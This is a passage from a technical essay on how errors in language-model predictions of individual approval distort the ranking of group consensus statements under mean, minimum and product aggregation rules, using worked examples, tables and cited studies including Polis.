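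Errors are likely to be somewhat correlated when one model makes the predictions for everybody, since it can repeat the same mistake for each member. Research on "digital twins", language models that answer surveys as particular real people, also suggests this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins stayed too close to the underlying language model, even when given a lot of information about each person. That model's mistakes about people in general will therefore tend to appear in every twin.

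Predictions that stay too close to a common answer distort the mean only if that answer is off. If the model predicts the group's true average for every member, the mean is exactly right even though all the individual predictions may be wrong. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a finding by Boelaert and colleagues that simulated answers on a given topic vary little and lean strongly in one direction, and that this direction changes unpredictably from topic to topic. A lean towards one side of a question would distort the ranking, because it raises the statements that favour that side and lowers the others, whereas a lean that raised every candidate statement equally would leave the ranking unchanged. If the direction changes with the topic, a correction worked out on speed limits may increase the error on food taxes.

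Approval models have an advantage over most digital twins because they take the person's own opinion on the question as input and are trained on real ratings. This should reduce the shared error, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

### How large the correlation might be

The best measurements come from the neighbouring field of language-model judges, which read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the verdicts of ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

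This study concerns judges, not models of individual people, and Hossain and colleagues warn against applying its figures to very different judges or tasks. An approval model's errors could be less correlated than the judges' errors, because it predicts a different member's opinion each time, while all ten judges answer the same question. Its errors could also be more correlated, because one model makes all the predictions and the ten judges come from five different models. Two judges trained from the same model, with only the random seed changed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. So 0.21 is useful as an illustration, but the true figure for an approval model could be higher or lower.

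The next table applies it to the running example, again with σ = 0.15. The group of 100 has 80 people with the approvals of the four contented members and 20 with those of the fifth, so the true means are unchanged. The calculation assumes that the shared errors on different statements are independent.

| Group | Error correlation | Standard error of a mean | A and B reversed | B and C reversed |
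|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 0 | 0.067 | 1% | 30% |
| 5 people | 0.21 | 0.091 | 4% | 35% |
| 100 people | 0 | 0.015 | almost never | 1% |
| 100 people | 0.21 | 0.070 | 1% | 31% |

The correlation makes a modest difference for five people, but for 100 it raises the standard error from 0.10σ to about 0.47σ, which removes nearly all the benefit of the larger group. A system that predicts the approval of 100 people with correlated errors of this size ranks B and C no more reliably than one that predicts for five people with independent errors.

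Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, describe the same problem in simulated surveys. In their illustration, the true share of people who would answer yes is 0.4 and the language model's share is 0.6. With up to six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it is narrow but misses the true share, and further answers only tighten it around 0.6. To address this, they use questions that real people have already answered to find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the real result often enough. They treat that number as the size of the human sample the model is worth.

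Since the members of a group rate the same statements, an operator could more directly measure how an approval model's errors correlate between members. After correcting each person's offset and scale, the operator would compute the covariance between two members' prediction errors across all the statements they both rated, then average it over many pairs. This average estimates ρσ², the part of the variance that remains however large the group is. Noise in the members' own ratings doesn't inflate the estimate, as long as that noise is uncorrelated between members.

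### Whether better or more varied models help

A more accurate model makes σ smaller, but it may also make ρ larger. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 63% for the ten open-weight judges on the same pairs. But the three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If an approval model's σ halved while its ρ rose from 0.21 to 0.56, the floor of σ√ρ would fall by less than a fifth.

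Mixing dissimilar models looks like a more promising way to get independent errors. The errors of a leading model and an open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker members. Someone combining two approval models this way would need to check that the second was accurate enough to be worth including.

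Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right about people, at least on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five language-model judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, two judges' scores correlated at 0.36, the same as two humans' scores, but a judge's and a human's correlated at only 0.21. On whether the answer met the task's requirements, which a rater can verify, the correlation between a judge and a human was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between two humans. Averaging more judges brought the result closer to the judges' common view but not to the human one. These judges again rated quality rather than predicting approval, but approval of a political statement has no verifiable answer, so the result for acceptability is probably the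 better guide.

### Small minorities

Systematic errors that affect only a few people hardly move the mean. If the model's predictions are off by the same amount δ for a fraction f of the group, a statement's mean shifts by fδ. For example, overestimating the approval of five people in a group of 100 by 0.50 each adds only 0.025 to the mean.

The same arithmetic applies to those people's true opinions. Suppose only five of the 100 feel like the fifth person in the running example, and the other 95 feel like the contented four. With perfect predictions, B has a mean of 0.88 and C has 0.905, so C comes first although five people reject it. If the model instead gives those five the same predictions as everyone else, B gets 0.90 and C gets 0.95. The error doesn't change the ranking, because perfect predictions would put B first only if more than a tenth of the group felt like the fifth person.

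A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts everyone well. The average error correlation wouldn't reveal the problem either, since only 10 of the 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 are within that five-person minority.

In a group of five, each person's rating makes up a fifth of the mean, so a strong objection counts for more than it would in a larger group. This may partly explain why dissenters fared fairly well under the mean in the original experiments. Bakker and colleagues found that the lowest rating in the group was also higher for statements selected by the mean than for those from any comparison model. This result is weak evidence that the mean would protect a single objector in a group of a hundred.

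An experiment in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* shows what happens to small groups at a larger scale, although it involved training a classifier, not ranking statements. The classifier predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, in a population that was about 85% white. When trained to minimise the average loss, weighted by group size, it did poorly for small and marginalised groups. Putting more weight on the worst-served groups first helped Black people (9.6% of the population) and then, as the weight increased further, Native Americans (1%). It also increased overfitting, because the result depended increasingly on data from a few hundred people.

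## Using the minimum: why the worst-predicted person decides

The minimum rule scores a statement by the lowest approval in the group, which protects people whom the mean can overlook. If one member would reject the statement, it scores low however large the group is. Because the system has only predicted approvals, the score is set by the member with the lowest prediction, called the pivotal person. That prediction can be the lowest either because the person dislikes the statement or because the model underestimated their approval.

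### Noise lowers the minimum

Even when every prediction is right on average, the lowest prediction is too low on average. Let k be the member with the lowest true approval. The predicted minimum can't exceed the prediction for k, since that is one of the numbers in the comparison. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_i \hat u_i\bigr]\le \mathbb{E}[\hat u_k]=u_k=\min_i u_i.$$

The shortfall is largest when many people are close to the bottom, because each of them adds another chance of a large negative error. The table gives the shortfall's average size when all true approvals are equal and the noise is independent and normal, with standard deviation σ.

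| People | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ | 2.51σ |

The predicted minimum falls short by different amounts for different statements, which can change their ranking. Suppose σ is again 0.15. All five people approve of statement A at 0.60, so its predicted minimum averages 0.60 − 1.16 × 0.15, or about 0.43. For statement B, one person's approval is 0.50 and the other four are at 0.90. Noise rarely pushes any of those four predictions below the fifth person's, so B's predicted minimum averages 0.49, close to the true 0.50. A should rank first because its true minimum is higher, but it does so only about 35% of the time.

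The rule thus penalises the evenly approved statement it is supposed to favour. Showing B instead of A lowers the group's minimum approval, which the rule is meant to maximise, by 0.10. Some groups would welcome this mistake because B's mean approval is 0.22 higher, but they would do better to choose a different rule than to rely on prediction errors.

A larger group doesn't solve the problem. In the group of 100, 80 people are like the contented four and 20 are like the fifth person. A now has 100 people tied at the bottom, and B has 20 people at 0.50. The average predicted minimum drops to 0.22 for both, so A and B are about equally likely to rank first. Under the mean, the same growth in the group nearly eliminated reversals, as long as the noise was independent.

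Adding 1.16σ back to every score doesn't help either, because it raises all the statements equally. The right correction differs by statement and depends on the true approvals, which are unknown. Correlated errors, which greatly distort the mean, slightly reduce this bias. The part of an error that everyone shares moves all the predictions for a statement together, so only the remaining part, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), affects whose prediction is lowest. At a correlation of ρ = 0.21, A's shortfall falls from 0.17 to 0.16.

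### When the model predicts one person badly

The calculation so far uses the same σ for everyone. Suppose instead that five people all have a true approval of 0.60 for a statement, and that σ is 0.05 for four of them and 0.25 for the fifth. If the predictions were equally accurate for all five, each person would have the lowest predicted approval 20% of the time. Here the fifth person has the lowest about 42% of the time, and their predicted approval in those cases averages 0.37. The statement's average score is 0.47, compared with 0.54 if σ were 0.05 for all five.

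The same person also has the highest prediction about 42% of the time, but the minimum rule ignores errors in that direction. When a system compares several statements that everyone likes equally, the ranking therefore depends largely on the random errors in one member's predictions. That member has something like a veto, but no useful extra influence, because random errors determine when the veto applies.

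The simulated users showed that people with unusual preferences are the most likely to be in this position. VPL, another personalised model that Zhao and colleagues tested, was right only 50.3% of the time for minority users in the Personal-LLM data, about the same as guessing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which sums over all pairs of responses, so common preferences contribute more signals and more consistent ones.

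A check against real votes also found people whose preferences the model failed to predict. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict how much 51 participants in an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, would approve of other people's comments. For each participant, they sampled five comments the person had voted for and five the person had voted against. The average prediction was higher for the supported comments for 84% of the participants, but not for the other eight.

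Fish and colleagues reasonably count this as a good result, but one such person is enough to make the minimum rule go wrong. About 57% of groups of five drawn from similar people would contain at least one. Given the confidence interval around the 84%, that share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths, and with only ten votes per person, some of the failures could be due to chance. A second query with different instructions was right about four of the eight but wrong about four other participants. Many of the failures therefore depended on how the researchers queried the model as well as on the person.

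### Shrinkage hides dissent

The opposite error, shrinkage, makes the minimum too high by pulling predictions for people the model has little data on towards the group average. Training a model to keep its errors small encourages this, because the average is the safest guess about them. The predictions then vary less between people than the true approvals do. If true approvals have a standard deviation of 0.20 across members and the model halves every distance from the average, the lowest true approval among five people is typically 0.23 below the average, while the lowest predicted approval is only 0.12 below it.

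Suppose the model predicts that the fifth person's approval of statement C is 0.70 when it is actually 0.05, and gets everything else right. C's minimum becomes 0.70, which beats A's 0.60. Its mean becomes 0.90 and its geometric mean 0.89, well above B's. All three rules now choose C, even though one member comes close to strongly rejecting it, so an operator who compared the rules would find that they agree.

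More realistically, the model shrinks the fifth person's predicted approval towards the approval of the other four on every statement. In the next table, the pull is the fraction of that distance the prediction moves. A pull of 0 means the predictions are correct, and A stays at 0.60 throughout.

| Pull | Prediction for B | Prediction for C | First under the minimum | First under the mean | First under the product |
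|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | A | B | B |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.32 | B | B | B |
| 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.55 | B | C | B |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 | B | C | C |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | C | C | C |

In this example, the minimum rule is the first to go wrong. B overtakes A under mild shrinkage, at a pull of 0.25, though this mistake is also mild. The minimum rule is the last to make the serious mistake of choosing C, which takes an extreme pull of 0.90, compared with 0.50 under the mean and 0.61 under the product.

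Noise and shrinkage can occur together, and because they push the predicted minimum in opposite directions, their effects may cancel on average. The average predicted minimum across many statements could then match the average true minimum even if, for most of those statements, the person with the lowest predicted approval is not the person with the lowest actual approval.

### Simulated groups that agree too much

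Experiments in which language models play the members of real groups provide some evidence about hidden dissent. These experiments often measure full consensus, which behaves much like a minimum because a single dissenter breaks it.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used records of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each participant was replaced by a language-model agent, which was given the answer that participant had chosen before the discussion, and the agents then discussed the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had posted at least one message, all members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of the human discussions, compared with 85.2% of the agent discussions in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. The gaps were almost the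 same in a second comparison, based on the answers people had actually submitted in 98 groups.

Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, and the 34-point gap has a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The original comparison, which he registered in advance, gave larger gaps of 62 and 72 points. But about a fifth of the human participants had never posted, and their old answers stayed in the records, which made human consensus look rarer than it was.

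Much of the excess agreement in chat mode came from the simulated discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full consensus fell from 87% to 31%. An approval model should avoid this part of the problem because it scores each member separately, without a discussion in which a dissenter could give way. In reasoning mode, however, consensus was 91% even without messages, because the agents independently reached the same correct answer to the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still reached consensus with messages visible, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. A model's own answer can evidently replace the one it was given for a person, whether or not the model's answer is right.

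A political statement has no correct answer to converge on, so these figures can't be applied to approval models. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of AI in hiring, with 20 people in all. In these, the agents changed their assigned opinions less than the humans did, but the sample is too small to show whether agents generally change opinions less or more than people do.

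A much larger dataset on contested opinions again suggests that language models overstate agreement. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 697 four-person groups discussing 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale before and after the discussion. The standard deviation of these ratings within groups fell by 0.10 among the humans, and by 0.34 when an off-the-shelf language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the participants. One participant who distrusted the mainstream news media gave the lowest rating at the start and still called the media very biased in the last round, but the agent playing that participant ended at the highest rating.

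Fine-tuning on the human conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than in the real groups, and the agent for the distrustful participant then ended at the lowest rating. The fine-tuned version is more comparable to approval models like the one Bakker and colleagues trained on human ratings. Its results suggest that training on data from real people can remove much of the false agreement, although Chuang and colleagues still found errors in how individual opinions changed.

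### How fragile the minimum is

The error in the predicted minimum, like the error in the predicted mean, can't exceed the largest individual error, β. The predicted minimum is at most β too high, because it can't exceed the prediction for the member who truly approves least, and that prediction is at most β too high. It is also at most β too low, because the member with the lowest prediction has a true approval no lower than the true minimum, and that member's prediction is at most β too low.

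Now let s* be the statement with the highest true score W and ŝ the one with the highest predicted score Ŵ. Then

$$W(\hat s)\ge \hat W(\hat s)-\beta\ge \hat W(s^*)-\beta\ge W(s^*)-2\beta.$$

The first and last steps use the bound on each score, and the middle step holds because the system chose ŝ. The chosen statement is therefore within 2β of the best one. The same argument works for the mean. With β = 0.10, the minimum rule might choose B over A, but it can't choose C, whose true minimum is 0.55 below A's.

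No method that uses only the predictions can guarantee more than this. If the model predicts 0.50 for everyone on two statements, the true approvals could be 0.50 + β for one and 0.50 − β for the other, and we couldn't tell from the predictions which is which.

Fish and colleagues obtain the same factor of two for a harder task. Their system selects a slate of several statements and matches each participant to one of them. With perfect predictions, it guarantees that no sufficiently large group is ignored, meaning that all its members would rate some statement within the budget at or above a certain level, yet every one of them is matched to a statement below that level. The guarantee weakens when predicted approvals can be off by β and the language model that writes the statements can miss the desired approval level by δ. It then rules out only cases where every member's matched statement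 falls short of that level by more than 2β + δ. On a six-point scale, a β of 1 alone allows a shortfall of 2 points out of a range of 5. Fish and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could guarantee a smaller shortfall.

The writing model's other errors, in how many supporters it finds and how long its statements are, mean that a group must be larger for the guarantee to cover it. A faster version of the procedure loses the guarantee entirely if the predictions contain any error. It requests a statement that people support at a given level, then uses the predictions to count supporters at that same level. If the predictions are too low for all of them, the count is zero and the procedure discards a good statement. The slower version also requests statements with higher levels of support, which still pass the count after an underestimate.

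Fish and colleagues then simulated 60 people with random opinions and increased all the errors together. The smallest errors reduced average approval of the matched statements by 0.23 points and approval at the 10th percentile by 0.53. With errors twice as large, both were about one point lower than without errors. Small errors lowered approval more among the least satisfied people than on average, at least with the slower version of the procedure.

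The worst-case bound is of limited practical use because normal noise has no fixed maximum. With five people and 16 statements, the largest of the 80 errors is typically about 2.7σ. At σ = 0.15 that makes β about 0.40, so the guarantee of being within 0.80 of the best statement rules out almost nothing under either rule. Typical errors are more informative. With independent noise, the mean over five people has a standard error of 0.067, while B's minimum has one of nearly 0.15 because it depends almost entirely on one prediction. The minimum lacks the benefit of averaging, and where several people are tied near the bottom, it is also biased downward.

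### Softer versions of the minimum

One response is to give the other members' approvals some weight. The table shows how several such compromises score the three statements when the predictions are correct. The last column shows how much C's score changes per unit of error in the fifth person's predicted approval.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
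| Isoelastic formula with α = 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.41 |
| Halfway between minimum and mean | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1 minus root-mean-square disapproval | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Second-lowest approval | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

Lowering α as a compromise can increase the effect of prediction errors. At α = 2, a small error in the dissenter's approval changes C's score more than three times as much as under the minimum. Pardeshi and colleagues give an upper limit for this whole family, the ratio of the highest possible approval to the lowest. With approvals between 0.05 and 0.95, the limit is 19, and it grows without bound as the lowest approval approaches zero.

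Mixing the minimum with the mean is safer than using the minimum alone. The mixture belongs to the Gini family of scores, which weight people by rank and give the least approving person the largest weight. Pardeshi and colleagues show that the error in such a score is at most the sum of the weights times the largest individual error. If the weights add up to 1, the chosen statement is therefore still guaranteed to be within 2β of the best one. However, an equal mixture ranks B above A. A returns to first place only if the fifth person gets more than three-quarters of the total weight, which removes most of the protection from averaging.

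A less familiar option is to combine disapprovals (1 minus approval) and prefer the statement with the lowest result. Squaring the disapprovals before averaging them gives large objections extra weight. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* proves that the error in such an average never exceeds the largest individual error. In the example, this rule gives the same order as the product rule (B, A, C) and is about a fifth as sensitive to the fifth person. But A and C are close, at 0.60 and 0.57. The two rules also rest on different ideas of fairness, since the product reacts to how close someone is to zero approval and this rule to how far they are from full approval.

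A low quantile of the predicted approvals ignores the few lowest predictions. In their first paper on generative social choice, Fish and colleagues ask a language model for the statement that maximises the r-th highest approval in a group. When r equals the size of the group, this is the minimum rule, which they describe as finding a lowest common denominator. Smaller values of r allow some people to be left out. With five people, even ranking by the second-lowest approval is too lenient, because it ignores the fifth person and puts C first.

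Independent noise also biases the tenth-lowest approval in a group of 100, a seemingly sensible compromise. For A, with everyone truly at 0.60, the tenth-lowest prediction averages 0.40. For B, with 20 people at 0.50, it averages 0.49, because the tenth-lowest is near the middle of those 20. Noise therefore puts B first about 96% of the time, even though A's true value is higher, compared with about half the time under the minimum. The tenth-lowest prediction varies less than the minimum but is still biased, so it gives the wrong order more consistently. It also allows nine people to reject a statement outright without affecting its score.

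Taking the minimum over group averages instead of individuals reduces the effect of noise. If the 20 dissenters form one group and the other 80 another, independent noise with σ = 0.15 gives the smaller group's average a standard error of only 0.034, and the rule reverses A and B about 2% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole group shares, and a group average can still hide a lone dissenter, as the overall mean does.

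The result also depends on the grouping. If the 20 dissenters are spread evenly over four groups of 25, every group's average is 0.82 for B and 0.77 for C, and the statements rank in the same order as under the mean. Grouping people by their predicted approvals would not reliably prevent this, because a model that shrinks the dissenters' predictions towards the majority's makes the dissenters look like part of the majority.

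## Using the product: errors near zero

Under the product rule, every member's prediction affects the score, but some affect it far more than others. Logarithms show by how much. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the members' log approvals, so the error in the log score is

$$\ln\hat W-\ln W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\hat u_i}{u_i}.$$

An error's effect on the score depends only on the ratio of predicted to true approval. Predicting 0.10 for someone whose true approval is 0.05 has the same effect as predicting 0.90 for someone at 0.45, because both predictions are twice the true value. In a group of five, either error multiplies the score by the fifth root of 2, or about 1.15.

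In the running example, the fifth person approves of statement C at 0.05. If the model predicts 0.10, C's geometric mean rises from 0.53 to 0.61 and C passes A, which has 0.60. If the model predicts 0.01, C's geometric mean drops to 0.38. Either error changes C's arithmetic mean by at most 0.01. If the model instead predicts 0.90 rather than 0.95 for one of the four contented people, which is also an error of 0.05, C's geometric mean falls by only 0.006.

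C passes A once the prediction for the fifth person exceeds about 0.095. That is 0.045 above the true value, or about a quarter of a step on the seven-point scale, so participants could not express a difference that small. With normal noise of σ = 0.15 in this one prediction and no other errors, C passes A 38% of the time. Under the minimum rule, the same noise would almost never put C ahead, because the prediction would have to exceed 0.60.

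Leaving out the n-th root limits the error in the score but doesn't make the ranking more stable. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) points out that the plain product is Lipschitz for utilities between 0 and 1, so its error is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the utilities, while the geometric mean has no such limit near zero. But the plain products of A and C are only 0.078 and 0.041, and C's changes by 0.81 per unit of error in the fifth person's approval, so the same error of 0.045 still closes the gap.

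### Noise lowers the log score

Overestimates and underestimates of the same size don't cancel in a logarithm. If the model predicts u + e, where e is a small error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ, then

$$\ln(u+e)\approx\ln u+\frac{e}{u}-\frac{e^2}{2u^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ln(u+e)]\approx\ln u-\frac{\sigma^2}{2u^2}.$$

With σ = 0.1, the bias is −0.125 for a person whose approval is 0.2 and −0.008 for a person whose approval is 0.8. If the model is equally likely to predict 0.1 or 0.3 for the first person, the average log prediction is 0.144 too low, which is close to the bias of −0.125.

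This bias counts against statements that someone dislikes. Suppose four people approve of a statement at 0.90 and the fifth at 0.20, which gives a geometric mean of 0.666. A second statement has 0.66 from all five and should rank just behind it. With the bias, their typical scores are 0.647 and 0.652, so the second ranks slightly ahead. Under the minimum, noise penalised the evenly approved statement instead.

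The plain product has no such bias on average if the errors are independent, because the expectation of a product of independent numbers is the product of their expectations. But on average a few large overestimates offset more frequent underestimates, so in a single ranking the score is more likely to be too low than too high.

The approximation fails when σ is close to u or larger. For C's fifth person, with σ = 0.15, it gives a bias of −4.5, which is meaningless. About 37% of the predictions for this person would be negative and so have no logarithm.

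### Zeros and negative scores

If the model predicts zero approval for one person, the product is zero whatever it predicts for the others. Some designers want this. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training chatbots, combines the user's welfare U and the language model's welfare L as √(UL) so that a zero on either side gives a total of zero. It also requires the total to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, but this fails when U is 0, because increasing L then leaves the total at 0. In a group, a statement that one person rejects completely therefore ties with one that everybody rejects.

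Zeros may be common. On a seven-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1, "strongly disagree" is exactly 0, so one such answer makes the statement's product 0 however high the others are, even when the model predicts perfectly.

Small samples can produce false zeros, as an example in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* shows. Everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while in a second group a fraction p has 1 and the rest have 0. The geometric mean of the two group averages is √p. If p is 1%, this is 0.10, but a random sample of 100 people from the second group includes nobody with a utility of 1 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The ordinary mean would be off by only 0.005. Giving the second group less weight in the geometric mean makes the error larger. At a weight of 10%, the true score is 0.63, but the same sample still gives an estimate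 of 0.

Negative scores cause a different problem. Two scores of −2 multiply to 4, just like two scores of 2, so a statement can gain from having a second opponent. With an odd number of negative scores, the product is negative and has no logarithm.

### How systems make scores positive

Bakker and colleagues tested the product rule in a separate experiment with human raters. The statements it selected did not have a reliably higher product of ratings than those selected by the mean or the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect the rules gave similar results because even the mean favoured statements that raised low ratings. They did not explain how they converted scores to positive values, and an unsuitable conversion could also have contributed.

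The choice of how to convert raw scores into approvals can by itself change the ranking of the statements. Suppose A gets a raw score of 0.41 from all five people, B gets 2.20 from four and 0 from the fifth, and C gets 2.94 from four and −2.94 from the fifth. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−r)), turns these scores into the approvals of the running example. The table shows each statement's geometric mean approval under the sigmoid and four other conversions, each applied in the same way to everyone.

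| Conversion of the raw scores | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | B, A, C |
| Add 3 | 3.41 | 4.66 | 2.33 | B, A, C |
| Add 4 | 4.41 | 5.68 | 4.76 | B, C, A |
| Exponential | 1.50 | 5.80 | 5.85 | C, B, A |
| Raise everything below 0.01 to 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.94 | C, B, A |

C comes first, second or last depending on a step that a programmer might add just to avoid an error message. The last conversion puts C first because it treats the fifth person's rejection of C the same as their indifference to B.

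The sigmoid always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it needs a correct zero point for the raw scores, which pairwise training doesn't provide. If every raw score were 1 lower, A would fall to 0.36 after the sigmoid and C only to 0.41, so their order would reverse.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* represents each member with a language model and avoids negative numbers by using the probability that model assigns to a statement as the member's utility. Multiplying these probabilities for each statement would give the same order as averaging their logarithms, which is the mean rule on another scale. The paper instead applies the product to lotteries over statements. It averages each member's probabilities over the lottery and multiplies the averages, so a very low probability for one statement doesn't bring the whole score close to zero.

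### Floors and added constants

The simplest fix is to raise every approval below some value f to f. This floor helps because the problem occurs only at the lowest approvals. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) notes that the geometric mean's derivative is infinite only where a utility is exactly zero.

A lower limit also helps a system that has only summary statistics of a population, such as the average approval and the average squared approval. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the average log approval from such statistics. With the averages of the first five powers of approval, the error is at most 0.05 if approvals lie between 0.05 and 0.95. If the lower end is 0.01, the bound rises to 0.52.

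The floor determines how far one person can lower a score. Without a floor, a single zero makes the score zero in a group of any size. With a floor of f, a member of a group of five who moves from full approval to complete rejection multiplies the geometric mean by the fifth root of f, which is 0.40 for a floor of 0.01 and 0.63 for a floor of 0.10. In a group of 100 with a floor of 0.01, the same change lowers the score by less than 5%. In the running example, any floor above 0.095 puts C ahead of A.

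Another fix is to add a constant c to every approval before multiplying. The scores in the next table have c subtracted afterwards to keep them comparable. The last column shows how much C's score changes per unit of error in the fifth person's predicted approval.

| Constant | A | B | C | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
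| 1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Mean rule | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

C overtakes A when the added constant c reaches about 0.08. As c grows, the scores approach the mean, because ln(c + u) is close to ln c + u/c when u is small compared with c, so averaging the logarithms is nearly the same as averaging the approvals. *An Axiomatic Theory* proves the same limit for the whole family of welfare functions. A designer who adds a large constant for safety has therefore nearly switched to the mean rule. Numbering the seven-point scale from 1 to 7, which put C ahead of A in an earlier example, is equivalent to adding a constant of 1/6.

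Other methods have an explicit setting for how much an objection counts. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms the several rewards for a text before adding them up, using a threshold for the lowest acceptable reward, so that many slightly positive rewards don't hide a critically low one. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) proposes giving each segment of a population a weight that shrinks exponentially with the distance between its approval and the lowest segment's approval. With a decay rate of 3, a weighted average of this kind over the five people gives A 0.60, B 0.72 and C 0.24. The order is the same as under the product, but a zero causes no special difficulty.

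Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, tie the strength of a veto to the size of the group that uses it. Under their criterion, the proportional veto core, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the statements to it. With five people and 16 statements, each person alone can block their three least favourite. Acting alone, the five can therefore block at most 15 statements, and at least one always survives even when people form groups. The criterion uses only each person's ranking of the statements, so it needs no zero point, floor or constant.

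### The consensus score in Polis

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, uses a product with built-in smoothing. Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software places people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into two to five opinion groups. For each comment and each group g, it then calculates

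$$P_g=\frac{1+\text{agree votes in }g}{2+\text{all votes in }g},$$

and multiplies the results over all groups. The platform's documentation, the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 1/2 when nobody has voted and prevent division by zero. Statisticians call this Laplace smoothing. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

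The Polis score multiplies smoothed approval rates observed in groups, whereas the product rule for consensus statements multiplies predictions for individuals. A lone dissenter in a large group therefore has little effect on the Polis score. But the score reacts to low numbers in the same way as the product rule. An example with one group of 40 people and another of four shows this.

| Comment | Agree, group of 40 | Agree, group of 4 | Product without smoothing | Polis score |
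|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 |
| Y | 28 | 3 | 0.525 | 0.460 |
| Z | 6 | 4 | 0.150 | 0.139 |

For X, the large group's rate is 37/42, or 0.88, and the small group's is 1/6, or 0.17. The four opponents keep X far below Y, as the designers intended. If one of them switched to "agree", X's score would double to 0.294, while one more supporter in the large group would raise it by less than 3%.

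Smoothing also reverses the order of X and Z. Without it, X scores zero because the small group unanimously opposes it. Smoothing raises the estimated approval of a group of four that unanimously rejects a comment from 0 to 1/6, and that of a group of 40 to 1/42. This minimum falls as votes come in, which makes sense because four votes are weak evidence that everyone like those voters disagrees. But how fast it falls depends on the 1 and 2 that Polis adds to the numerator and denominator. If Polis added 0.1 and 0.2 instead, X would score 0.02 and Z 0.15, so Z would again rank above X.

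The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary considerably with how the software draws the groups. Suppose one group contained the four opponents of X and 20 of its supporters, and the other contained the remaining 20 people, 16 of them supporters. X would then score 0.62. If 17 of Y's supporters were in the first group and 14 in the second, Y would score 0.47 and fall behind X. Polis also uses estimates when it draws the map. It fills in each vote that a person didn't cast with the average vote on that comment, so people who vote rarely may look more typical than they are.

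### Where the product is the safer rule

When scores are not close to zero, the product has much of the mean's stability. If all five people approve of A at 0.60 and σ is 0.15, noise lowers A's geometric mean by about 0.015 on average, compared with 0.17 for the minimum. Noise reverses the correct order of A and B about 2% of the time under the product and 1% under the mean. Under the minimum, the correct order is the opposite, and noise usually reverses it. The product is more stable than the minimum because it uses everyone's score instead of only the lowest.

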